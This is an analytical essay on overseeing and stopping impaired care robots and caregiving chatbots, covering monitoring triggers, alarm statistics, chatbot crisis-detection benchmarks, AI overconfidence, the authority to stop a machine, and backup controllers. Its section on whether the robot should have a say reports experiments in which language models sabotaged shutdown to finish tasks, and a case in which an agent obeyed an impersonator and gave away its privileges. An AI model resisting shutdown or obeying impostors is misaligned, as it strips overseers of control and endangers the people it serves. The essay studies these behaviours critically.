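The alert was performing poorly even before the pandemic. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. When the software gave an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of developing sepsis during the rest of the stay, so staff would have to assess eight people to find one case. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The hospital therefore lost less by turning it off than it would have lost by turning off a reliable alarm. The case also shows that comparing a system only with its own past performance won't reveal that it was never good enough.

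### The ARC-2 proposal

Eide and Holt's ARC-2 proposal would combine several kinds of evidence. It allows a margin around the robot's certified behaviour and surroundings. If the robot moves outside that margin, the operator must respond in a way that has been planned beforehand. The proposal measures four kinds of deviation:

- Model deviation is a change in the safety-related behaviour of the underlying AI model, for example after an unapproved update.
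- Cognitive deviation is a decline in an ability that certification tested, such as noticing people. Repeating the full test takes time, so the operator watches indirect signs and repeats it if they look bad.
- Operational deviation is a change in how the work goes, which sensor and motor records may reveal. Lifts might start to take longer, for example.
- Environmental deviation is a change in the surroundings since certification, such as a lower bed.

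Eide and Holt judge a robot by its worst confirmed result, because an average can hide a dangerous failure. A robot that averages 0.85 out of 1 but once fell to 0.20 in a particular setting poses a different risk from one that always scores 0.60. They set aside a single bad result until it happens again or someone establishes that it wasn't a measurement error, because otherwise the robot would eventually lose all its permissions through occasional sensor errors. This is a weakness when faults are intermittent, since the resident's camera might misjudge one distance and then work properly for a week. Eide and Holt acknowledge that the delay could slow the response to a real failure, and that nobody knows how long it should be.

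They also distinguish four layers of triggers, with a different response to each:

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a hard limit | A collision, excessive force or sudden entry into an unapproved area | Immediate move towards a safe state |
| Extreme loss of one ability | The robot no longer recognises that people are present | Fewer permissions at once, and a new evaluation |
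| A "spiral", in which large deviations grow quickly across connected subsystems | Vision, balance and grip all deteriorate together | Fewer permissions and a new evaluation, then suspension if the decline continues |
| A high combined risk score | Several small deviations | More monitoring, fewer tasks or closer supervision |

The camera fault in the resident's case might not set off the first three triggers in time. It affects one sensor, so it isn't a spiral, and it may be too brief to look like the loss of an ability. The force limit would catch it only after the arm had pressed against her. Her safety would depend on the combined score, which is the hardest trigger to set because it has to detect small deviations without constant false alarms.

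ARC-2 is an unvalidated preprint that Eide and Holt describe as a draft for review. They give no threshold for any of the triggers, because they have no data from robots in service. They also have no figures for missed faults or false alarms, even from a simulation, and consider this the most important gap in their work. An operator could use the proposal to decide what to monitor, but not to decide what level should trigger an alarm.

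### How much an alarm proves

Suppose an agency's robots work 10,000 shifts, and 1% of the shifts involve an impairment. A monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the impaired shifts and, by mistake, in 5% of the healthy ones. That gives 90 real alarms from the 100 impaired shifts and 495 false alarms from the 9,900 healthy ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

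Only about 15% of the alarms are real, even though the monitor detects nine in ten impairments, because healthy shifts are so much more common than impaired ones. The absence of an alarm is better evidence, since only 10 of the 9,415 shifts without one involve an impairment.

Most alarms come from healthy robots, so if the agency sent a carer or suspended lifting after every one, its staff would soon start to ignore them. The agency should usually run a quick check first. For instance, the robot could measure its distance to a mark at a known position on the bed frame. Suppose this check also detects 90% of impairments, wrongly fails 5% of healthy robots, and makes errors that are independent of the monitor's. It would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so a robot flagged by both the monitor and the check would have about a 77% chance of being impaired. However,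 the check would also wrongly clear nine impaired robots.

We can combine these chances with the invented risks for the resident, in which a healthy robot injures her in 0.1% of lifts and an impaired one in 5%. After one alarm, the expected injury rate is about 0.85% per lift, still below the 2% at which restricted mode becomes safer. After a failed check it is about 3.9%, so the robot should stop lifting her. If she is asleep when the alarm sounds, the robot can also delay any lift for the few minutes the check takes, with almost no harm to her.

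If the possible harm is grave enough, the operator should instead suspend lifting first and check afterwards. This applies if an impaired robot would injure her in more than about 12% of lifts, because one alarm then pushes the expected injury rate above 2%. It also applies at the original 5% if the injuries the robot causes are on average more than 2.3 times as severe as those she suffers getting up alone.

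Sometimes there is no time to check. If a sensor indicates that the arm is crushing her ribs, the robot should relieve the pressure immediately, even if most such readings turn out to be false. A chatbot whose user seems to be planning suicide should likewise bring in a person at once, because the user may die if it misses a real crisis, while a false alarm may cause only a few awkward minutes. Eide and Holt reason similarly when they match unreliable triggers to responses that cause little disruption and reserve immediate action for hard limits.

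### Testing long conversations

A conversational caregiver can fail without a fault that a sensor could detect. It may respond well to a worried message and then, ten messages later, recommend a dose of medicine. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tests for failures of this kind in chatbots that support family caregivers, such as a daughter looking after her mother with dementia. The people in the test are the carers, not the people receiving care.

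Madad ran four language models through 17 scripted scenarios. Five scenarios had 3 to 5 turns, nine had 8 to 12, and three had more than 20 turns spread over several sessions. Another language model then judged the answers on safety, compliance with an Illinois law against medical advice from AI, sensitivity to trauma, respect for the user's circumstances, and memory.

The models scored between 65.4% and 75.9% overall, but only between 11.8% and 44.8% on safety. Madad treats the safety score as the percentage of crises a model detected, although it also reflects the quality of the response. The average detection rate was 36.9% for direct statements such as "I want to die" and 13.8% for indirect signs such as stockpiling pills. The model with the best safety score often broke the rule against medical advice and had the worst overall score, so an operator choosing by overall score would have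 rejected it.

Madad concludes that products need fixed rules that direct users in crisis to help, including rules triggered by keywords. Keyword rules would catch some direct statements, but they could miss a carer who says she doesn't know how much longer she can keep going.

The test has serious limits. It used scripted conversations and only simulated the months between sessions. Three long scenarios are too few to show how a system behaves over a year of daily use. Madad relied on a single AI judge, made by the same company as one of the four models, and had not yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. He also works for GiveCare, which publishes the benchmark.

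GiveCare's *Key Findings*, a later and larger version, covers 2,164 transcripts from 22 models, and people labelled two samples of 40 answers each. When a carer said she was afraid of hurting the person she looked after because she was exhausted, 9 of 40 answers treated this as tiredness and missed the danger. When a carer wished she could fall asleep and not wake up, 7 of 40 gave a crisis number but told her that she didn't mean it. The samples are small, so the true rates could be much lower or higher. For 9 out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 38%.

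GiveCare's *Methodology* reports that the automated scoring matched human decisions about serious failures in all 60 conversations checked. That is encouraging, but a method that was wrong in one conversation out of 20 would still match all 60 about 5% of the time. The benchmark checks whether a chatbot encourages users to seek human help, but not whether a handover to a person works. *Methodology* also cites a study in which mental health chatbots began to drift around the fourth or fifth turn, so a test of single answers would miss much of the problem.

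Operators may want an AI judge to monitor real conversations too, since nobody can read them all. High agreement with human reviewers can be misleading. If 95% of conversations are safe, a judge that labels every conversation safe agrees with the reviewers 95% of the time and never finds a problem. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. Norman and two co-authors (2026) evaluated 21 AI judges over about 541,000 judgments and found that kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement on one widely used test. The MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a more careful approach, in which human experts rate the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the judges' verdicts.

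### Can the system judge itself?

The robot is present at every lift, so its own estimate of whether the lift will succeed would be a convenient warning. The estimate would have to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the lifts it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. The robot's confidence would also have to be lower before failures than before successes. A robot that gives every lift a 95% chance and succeeds in 95% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't be used to predict which lifts will fail.

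A fault can impair both a system's performance and its estimate of that performance. If a robot calculates its confidence from the same camera that guides its arm, a knocked lens may cause it to misjudge a distance without lowering its confidence. A conversational system that fails to recognise a suicidal message may, for the same reason, rate its reply as acceptable.

Even unimpaired robots can be poor at assessing their own performance. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) examined a vision-language-action model, a type of AI that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. In simulation, the model completed 58 of 100 household-style test tasks. When a failed attempt was randomly paired with a successful one, the model's confidence in its movements was lower for the failure only about 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

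After the model trained on examples of both outcomes, the figure rose to about 74%, but the average number of completed tasks fell from 58 to 55. A small separate detector, which left the robot's movements unchanged, reached 64%. The test was too small to show that the trained model was better. For a care robot, the separate detector seems safer because it can't make the lifting worse. Godwin did not test calibration, set an alarm threshold or use a physical robot.

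Training on failures is also a problem in care, because developers can't let a robot drop residents to collect examples. *VLAConf* (2026) avoids this by learning its underlying score from successful demonstrations alone. It estimates the chance that an attempt will succeed from the images and joint positions so far, without changing the robot's controls. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) instead proposes adjusting the confidence figures, partly with a statistical correction called Platt scaling. Such corrections rely on how often the robot succeeded in the past, so if a fault lowers its success rate, they are out of date when the operator needs them.

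Language models tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then asked another copy of each model to review the work and estimate the chance that it was correct. The estimates averaged 73%, 77% and 61%, but the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Seeing the finished work didn't clearly help, as estimates made before the work began were at least as good at separating successes from failures.

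Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the share of failed tasks that it confidently approved from 72% to 45%. For one model, however, this instruction only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, and Platt scaling would have corrected them better.

Asking several models offers limited protection because they can make the same mistakes. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers told them to look for problems, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

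Other experiments on computer tasks support the general pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 programming problems, although most could tell easier problems from harder ones better than chance. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared three newer models, whose predictions exceeded their true success rates by 13, 22 and 38 percentage points. On a harder set of tasks, all three lowered their predictions, but their performance fell further, so the gaps grew by 2 to 3 points.

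That last result is the closest to the resident's case because it shows confidence lagging behind a drop in performance. But performance dropped because the tasks were harder, and the models were undamaged. None of the experiments introduced a fault into a working system and measured whether its self-assessment got worse, and none involved caregiving. A manufacturer could test this by shifting the camera lens slightly and recording the robot's confidence before each lift of a weighted dummy.

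Until someone has done this, an operator can treat a system's low confidence as a reason for a simple check, but should not use its high confidence to overrule a second sensor or a carer's report. If the system argues that it should stay in service because its users depend on it, that argument is not independent evidence for keeping it in service.

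## Who should decide whether it continues?

Whoever has the authority to stop the robot will lack information that someone else has, and may not have time to ask for it. At two in the morning, for example, the robot's records may show a failed distance check, while the resident can feel where its arm is. The operator knows which carers are on duty, and the manufacturer can switch off lifting over the internet.

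### Four questions about stopping a machine

Perez (2026), who teaches law at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* that people need more than a stop button to stop a machine. He divides the problem into four questions: what someone can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts.

Anyone can see that a person is caught in an escalator, and anyone may press the red button to stop it. In an oil refinery, an abrupt stop can cause an explosion or a toxic release, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. California lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. On many trains, a passenger can pull the alarm at any time, but between stations the driver decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform.

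A care robot can resemble any of these. When it is parked in the hall and nobody needs it, a neighbour could switch it off as easily as an escalator. When it is holding the resident, it is more like the refinery, because how it stops matters as much as whether it stops. If its speech runs on another company's servers and its fall alarm goes to a call centre, switching off one part may leave the others running or disable them. Perez thinks AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are the hardest case. The developer, the user's organisation and the cloud company can each stop only part of such a system, and the system may find a way around the stop.

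### The people closest to the resident

The resident feels pain and pressure before any record reaches an engineer, and she can object within a second if she can speak or reach a button. However, she can't tell how often the camera fails, and she won't notice if the fall alarm has silently stopped working. She may stop a good lift because she is frightened, or put up with a bad one because she dreads losing her only help at night. She can be responsible for the risks she chooses to take with her own body, but it would be unfair to blame her for misjudging how reliable the camera is.

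There is some evidence that older people want this control. In Poland, Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues introduced a humanoid robot to 48 older users of day-care centres and 53 professional caregivers, some of them still students (*The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, 2023). After group sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

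| Statement | Older people | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| The older person should have control over the robot | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| She should be able to switch it off in specific situations, such as friends' visits | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| If its owner has switched it off, it should turn itself back on after a while | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Older adults are able to manage with the robot | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The automatic restart is meant for an owner who forgets that the robot is off. Restarting makes sense if the robot works properly, but it would be dangerous if the owner had switched the robot off because it was hurting her. After such a stop, the robot could safely turn its reminders and fall alarm back on, but not its lifting function. The participants were volunteers who had met the robot once, and none of these statements mentions a fault.

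A daughter acting as surrogate knows what her mother valued before the dementia, so she can judge whether a decision fits those values. She can't judge whether the robot's camera is reliable, and she depends on the operator to explain the fault. At night, it may take an hour to reach her. She may also need the robot in order to sleep or keep her job, which gives her a reason to play down its failures.

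Other relatives may be too ready to get rid of a robot. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (AboJabel and Abo-Rass, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people who cared for a parent. The interviewees were told about an imaginary robot that helped a widow living alone by doing household tasks, fetching things and reminding her to take her medicine. Eighteen of the 20 strongly opposed it, partly because they feared it would malfunction. One daughter worried that it would give the wrong medicine, and another that it would break down just as the woman asked for water.

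Their main reason, however, was a belief that children have a moral duty to look after their parents themselves. They preferred even a nursing home to a robot. A relative with these views might demand that the operator withdraw the robot after a minor fault because she objects to having a robot at all. The sample was small and entirely Muslim, and AboJabel and Abo-Rass excluded relatives of people with dementia, so the resident's own family might see things differently.

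A carer in the room can see both the robot and the person it is looking after, and can act in seconds. But he may not know what caused a strange movement or whether it will happen again. If he has six other people to look after, he has a reason to let the robot carry on. He is responsible for what he did when he saw the problem, but not for the choice of robot.

Some carers worry about who will be blamed when a care robot fails. For *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* (2026), An, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 31 nursing assistants at five facilities in Chengdu, China. One asked who would be at fault if a robot detected danger but didn't raise the alarm: the assistant who hadn't checked in time, or the robot, which can't take responsibility. Another wondered whether she would have to watch for malfunctions while caring for residents,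 and expected families to blame the facility if something went wrong.

Most of these assistants had never used a care robot, so they were describing their expectations. But one reported that her facility fined her when she was new for breaking a rule she didn't know existed, while an assistant elsewhere said her managers respond to mistakes with training. A carer who expects a fine may hesitate to stop a robot in case it turns out to be working properly. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 298 caregivers in three other countries, the United States, Mexico and Chile. They generally viewed care robots positively, but they had concerns about dependability and also wanted human oversight.

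A clinician knows what a missed lift or a fall would do to the patient, such as how soon she would develop a pressure sore. This matters even more when the machine gives treatment, as an insulin pump does. But it may take hours to reach a doctor, who has probably never tested the robot and may give whatever advice is easiest to defend later. Clinicians can be held responsible for their medical advice, though they gave conflicting advice about the recalled breathing machines.

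### Organisations at a distance

The operator knows who is on duty, how long a carer will take to arrive and whether its other robots have had the same fault. If it has someone on call, it can act within minutes. But extra carers cost money, so it has a reason to keep the robot running, and it may see a suspension as an admission of fault. NEDA, for instance, first called the complaint about Tessa a lie. Even so, the operator chose the robot and arranged the staffing, so it can answer for more of the outcome than anyone else, and it can send help.

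A manufacturer can compare thousands of robots, so it may notice a bad update before any operator does, and it can disable a function in seconds. But unless the robots or their operators report it, the manufacturer doesn't know who is being moved into a wheelchair or who has a carer nearby. It may delay action to protect sales, or disable everything to limit its liability. It can answer for the design and the updates, but not for how a care home runs its night shift.

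Public authorities can collect reports from many operators and force a reluctant manufacturer to act. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX a few days after the second of two fatal crashes, before investigators had found the cause. The other main aviation regulators had already done so. A few days is fast for a regulator, but too slow to help someone whom an impaired caregiver is already lifting. Officials don't profit from sales, but they may fear criticism for acting too late or too early. They answer to legislators and to courts, which can overturn their orders.

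### Should the robot have a say?

The robot is present at every lift and can react in a fraction of a second, but its judgment may depend on the faulty camera, and it can't compensate anyone or lose a licence. It might also continue against people's wishes. Perez cites experiments in which language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for some models. In more realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. None of the systems was a care robot, and Perez warns that the high-pressure tests were artificial and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in real use.

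He concludes that a stop must depend on controls that the system can't alter. A care robot should therefore be allowed to interrupt its own lift, because it may be the first to detect a problem, but it should not be able to prevent someone else from stopping it or decide for itself that it is fit to start lifting again.

Obeying too readily is also a fault. In another case Perez describes, an AI agent took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. A care robot should lower the resident if a visitor shouts "stop", but it shouldn't let the visitor erase its settings or turn off the fall alarm.

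### Who has stopped AI systems in practice

Perez also studied reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to see what had stopped the AI systems involved. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents, following the same instructions. He then removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

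The study doesn't count a system as stopped if it was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing minor bruises, and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, which was too late to count as a stop.

In the other 241 incidents, an organisation usually stopped the system. Companies and other private bodies withdrew it in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. An automatic cut-off stopped it in the other 32.

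Perez then asked what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but not available, usually because nobody had the legal authority to use an existing method (506 cases). Among the incidents of physical harm, however, the missing element was technical in 51 of 64. This small group is the most relevant to lifting robots, because a carer's legal right to stop a lift is of little use if the robot has no safe way of stopping.

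The two language models' answers matched in 80% of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the differences. He also checked 24 incidents, most of them difficult, where the answers had matched, and changed the coding of five. The overall split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on his decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

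The study gives no separate figures for care settings, so it can't show how often people stop impaired caregivers. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so a carer who quietly interrupts a bad lift will probably never appear in it. The coding also doesn't record what happened to people who relied on the system, so the 80% is not the share of incidents in which someone should have stopped the system. If the system were a ventilator, leaving an available stop unused could be the right decision.

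### A woman who wants to keep a faulty robot

Suppose a woman with full mental capacity lives next door to the resident and has the same robot with the same camera fault. An engineer estimates that it injures her in 5% of lifts. The operator wants to suspend lifting and send a carer, who takes 40 minutes to arrive. The woman would rather risk a bruise than wait for a stranger to take her to the toilet.

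The engineer knows more about the robot than the woman it cares for does, but she knows better how bad it is for her to wait. Suppose she needs to get up on half of all nights and, unlike the resident, always waits when the robot asks her to. If w is again the harm of one wait as a fraction of the harm of one injury, her expected harm per night is 0.5w in restricted mode and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 in full operation. Full operation is better for her if one wait is more than a twentieth as bad as an injury. The engineer can estimate the 5% risk of injury, but only the woman herself can say whether a wait is that bad.

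The operator may refuse her request to keep the robot running if it thinks the robot is unsafe, and her consent doesn't cover a carer working beside it. Similarly, a taxi company can keep a car with bad brakes off the road even if a passenger says he doesn't mind. But she can't get another robot that night the way the passenger can call another company.

The operator should therefore be able to suspend lifting immediately, but only for a few days while an engineer tests the robot with a weighted dummy. If the tests give a reasonable estimate of the risk, the woman in its care should choose among the options that don't endanger anyone else. One option might be to let the robot lift her only when a second sensor's reading matches the camera's. If the operator still refuses to allow lifting, it should give her its reasons and let someone independent review them. If she owns the robot, she is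 also its operator, and other people have less reason to overrule her unless the robot endangers someone else.

### A resident who orders the robot off during a lift

Suppose the resident with dementia is in the robot's arms, halfway to her wheelchair, and shouts "Turn it off!" Cutting the power might drop her or leave her hanging there. Ignoring her could injure her if she is shouting because the arm is in the wrong place.

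Nobody can assess a woman's mental capacity while a robot is lifting her, but her order to stop is reason enough to interrupt the transfer, even if she doesn't understand what cutting the power would do. The robot should move her to the nearest supported position, such as the bed or the wheelchair, and then stop. The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX similarly let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

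The robot also has to show the resident that it is responding. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez reports that investigators linked the spread of fear to the lack of a visible response. If the robot silently carries the resident to the bed, she may think it is ignoring her and try to struggle free. It should say "I'm putting you down now" and start to lower her straight away.

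The robot may misunderstand what she wants. One of the nursing assistants in Chengdu described a man who says "sit down" when he wants to stand up. Another questioned whether a robot could tell if someone who cries out at a light touch is in pain or wants attention. These mistakes matter less if the robot safely lowers her whenever she seems to object, because a mistake then usually just leaves the transfer unfinished.

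Once she is in bed, she may forget the order and ask the robot to lift her again. It should not do so until the carer has looked at both her and the robot. If she objects to every lift for a week, her surrogate and a clinician need to find out whether she is frightened, in pain or opposed to the robot itself. The operator shouldn't solve the problem by making the robot less responsive to her.

### A manufacturer that disables every unit

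In the last case, a manufacturer learns that its robots have injured several people and disables lifting on every unit at midnight. A remote decision had a similarly wide reach in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while giving the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the models for all foreign nationals.

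Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter to block the method and restored access in stages, with Fable 5 returning worldwide on 1 July.

Perez doesn't report that any care system used these models, or that the withdrawal harmed anyone receiving care. The case is relevant to care robots because the company couldn't separate the users it had to cut off from the rest, so it cut off everyone.

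A robot manufacturer that can't tell which units are faulty faces the same choice. Suppose again that there are 10,000 robots in homes like the resident's, but that only 2,000 of them have the camera fault. Using the earlier invented risks, in which a faulty robot injures someone in 5% of lifts and a healthy one in 0.1%, the expected injuries per night are:

| Manufacturer's decision | Injuries per night |
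|---|---|
| Leave all 10,000 in full operation | 54 |
| Disable all 10,000 completely | 400 |
| Put all 10,000 in restricted mode | 100 |
| Put only the 2,000 faulty robots in restricted mode | 24 |

Even restricted mode does more harm than good here if the manufacturer applies it to every robot, because it would reduce injuries only if more than about 39% of the robots had the fault. The manufacturer should therefore first identify the faulty robots, for instance with the distance check at the bed frame.

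A manufacturer should be able to block further lifts by robots that fail this check, because it may learn of the danger before the operators do. It shouldn't interrupt a lift in progress or switch off the fall alarm and reminders, and it should warn operators in time for them to call in more carers. If nobody can reach a resident that night, her operator should be able to postpone the block, but not if the robot is more dangerous than her getting up alone, which in this example means injuring her in more than 8% of lifts.

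### One decision-maker or several?

If one person or organisation makes the whole decision, everyone knows whom to call, nobody argues about who is in charge, and somebody has to answer for the result. The Chengdu nursing assistants would also know who is responsible for a missed alarm. The operator is the best candidate, because it knows the staffing and can change it. But its manager can't see the arm pressing into the resident's ribs, and the operator's financial interest in keeping the robot running makes it a poor judge of when the robot is safe again.

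The alternative is to divide authority according to how urgent the decision is:

| Decision | Who makes it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt a movement safely | Anyone present, or the robot | A reasonable suspicion, or an objection from the person in its arms |
| Restrict the robot and send a fallback | The operator, after consulting the resident or her surrogate where there is time | A failed check, an injury or repeated reports |
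| Restrict many robots of the same model | The manufacturer or a public authority | Evidence that they share a dangerous fault |
| Resume the restricted function | The operator, once someone independent of it and the manufacturer has reviewed the repair | Tests in the conditions where the fault appeared |

This division suits care better because the people who can act fastest get a power that does little harm if they are wrong. Longer-lasting decisions go to people with more information and more accountability. The FAA also separated stopping from resuming when it grounded the 737 MAX on preliminary evidence but let each aircraft fly again only after specified repairs. People without an account or password must be able to stop the robot too. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent lets an oven overheat and the only person at home is a child who cannot stop the agent. A temporary carer on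 her first night could be just as helpless if the robot obeys only registered users.

One objection is that the process could take too long, particularly at the last stage. Suppose an engineer has repaired the camera properly but the independent review takes 30 nights. The resident's chance of at least one injury in that time is 26% with the robot in restricted mode, compared with about 1.5% if the repaired robot were lifting her. The review therefore needs a deadline of a few days, and the operator should provide a night carer until it is finished. For a minor fault, such as a dirty lens, a technician from another agency could do the review the same day.

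Another objection is that if anyone is allowed to stop a machine, nobody may feel responsible for doing so. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests that people need to know they are allowed to press the button.

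A care home could tell every carer and visitor how to interrupt a robot during a lift, and name one person on each shift who must respond to every interruption. It should also promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake. The robot can record who stopped it and when, so that the home can still find out what happened when many people have the power to stop it.

Needless stops are a third problem. One British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, until a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled her. Railways fine people who misuse alarms, but fining a woman with dementia for shouting at a robot would be cruel and wouldn't stop her.

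A needless stop should cause little disruption. If the resident is safely in bed, a single alarm justifies pausing the robot for a few minutes for a camera check, but the operator should wait for a failed check before putting the robot in restricted mode for the whole night.

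## How can a system reduce its role without abandoning the person?

Restricted mode helps the resident only if the robot can still do something safe and useful once its camera is unreliable. Before the fault appears, the manufacturer and operator have to give the robot a way to set her down without the camera, arrange for someone to come to her, and plan for the robot's return to work or retirement.

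### A simpler controller in reserve

When a machine's main software is too complicated to verify, engineers often use a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler and more thoroughly tested one stands by. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the machine is about to leave the conditions in which that controller can keep it safe. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used the design in pacemakers, aircraft electronics and remote-controlled cars.

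The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

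That system had to act before the jet was too low to recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which currently break no safety limit, from recoverable ones, from which the simpler controller can keep the machine within those limits. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but its brakes cannot stop it in time. The decision module must therefore switch to the simpler controller while the machine is still in a recoverable state.

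For a robot arm moving towards the resident, we can work out the last safe moment. If the arm moves at speed v, starts braking after a delay t and slows at rate a, it needs a distance of at least

d = vt + v² / (2a).

Suppose the delay is 0.1 seconds and the arm slows by 0.5 metres per second every second. The arm then needs 6 centimetres to stop from 20 centimetres per second, and 2 centimetres to stop from half that speed.

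*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies abrupt switches between the two controllers as another difficulty and proposes blending their commands. Blending would be gentler on someone in the robot's arms, but it would leave the suspect controller partly in charge. It would be safer to switch completely and have the simpler controller move slowly at first.

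The designer also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the machine is safe again, and latched if it waits for a specified condition. An unlatched robot with an intermittent camera fault could switch back and forth between controllers several times during one lift. A care robot should be latched, and the main controller should get control back only after someone has checked the robot.

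In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this design that chooses among several backup controllers according to the situation. They deliberately introduced faults while mobile robots followed a path, and report that the design kept the robots safe. Following a path is much easier than lowering a frightened woman onto a bed, and none of these tests involved a robot holding a person.

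### When both controllers use the same camera

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) explains that both controllers receive the same sensor data in the standard design. Having two controllers protects the resident if the main software makes a bad decision, but not if the camera gives both the wrong distance.

Suppose the camera reads 10 centimetres too far, and the decision module is set to switch to the backup controller when the arm is 6 centimetres from her. When the arm touches her ribs, the camera still shows 10 centimetres, so the backup controller has not taken over, and it would not have done so even if its software were perfect. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety guarantees come from a mathematical model of the machine and are invalid when the real machine departs significantly from that model.

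Switching at 16 centimetres would allow for the error, but the robot could never get an arm under her back. Lifting requires contact, so the backup controller needs touch and force sensors. It should also move the arm slowly, because after the first touch the arm would travel up to 6 centimetres further at the original speed but only 2 at half speed, and padding could absorb much of that.

Adding a second copy of the same equipment is less useful. *Perception Simplex* (2022) notes that copies share the same design faults, and recommends doing the job in different ways, as when a vehicle finds its position both by GPS and by measuring its own motion. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe how this works in a driverless car. The main software identifies obstacles by machine learning. A separate program looks for them with laser measurements and a simpler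 method, which is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are tall or near enough, so the car also has to keep its speed low enough to stop for them. A robot maker should similarly state what its backup sensors can't detect, such as a hand caught under the resident's hip.

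In the earlier version of that design, the safety program could only bring the car to a full stop. Bansal and colleagues' version first reports to the main software which limit its plan would break and requests another plan. It overrides the main software only if the new plan also fails the check. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe, provided that the check is sound, a safe action exists and the sensors are working within their stated limits. A care robot could use the same procedure when an arm is coming in at a bad angle. If the camera may be faulty, the robot should skip the request and let the backup controller lower her.

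The controllers can share other faults too. If they run on one computer, an operating system crash can disable both, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) describes later designs that put the backup controller and the decision module on separate hardware. In a lifting robot, the backup also needs its own power supply, because if the controllers share a battery, both stop when it dies.

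### The steps of a safe transition

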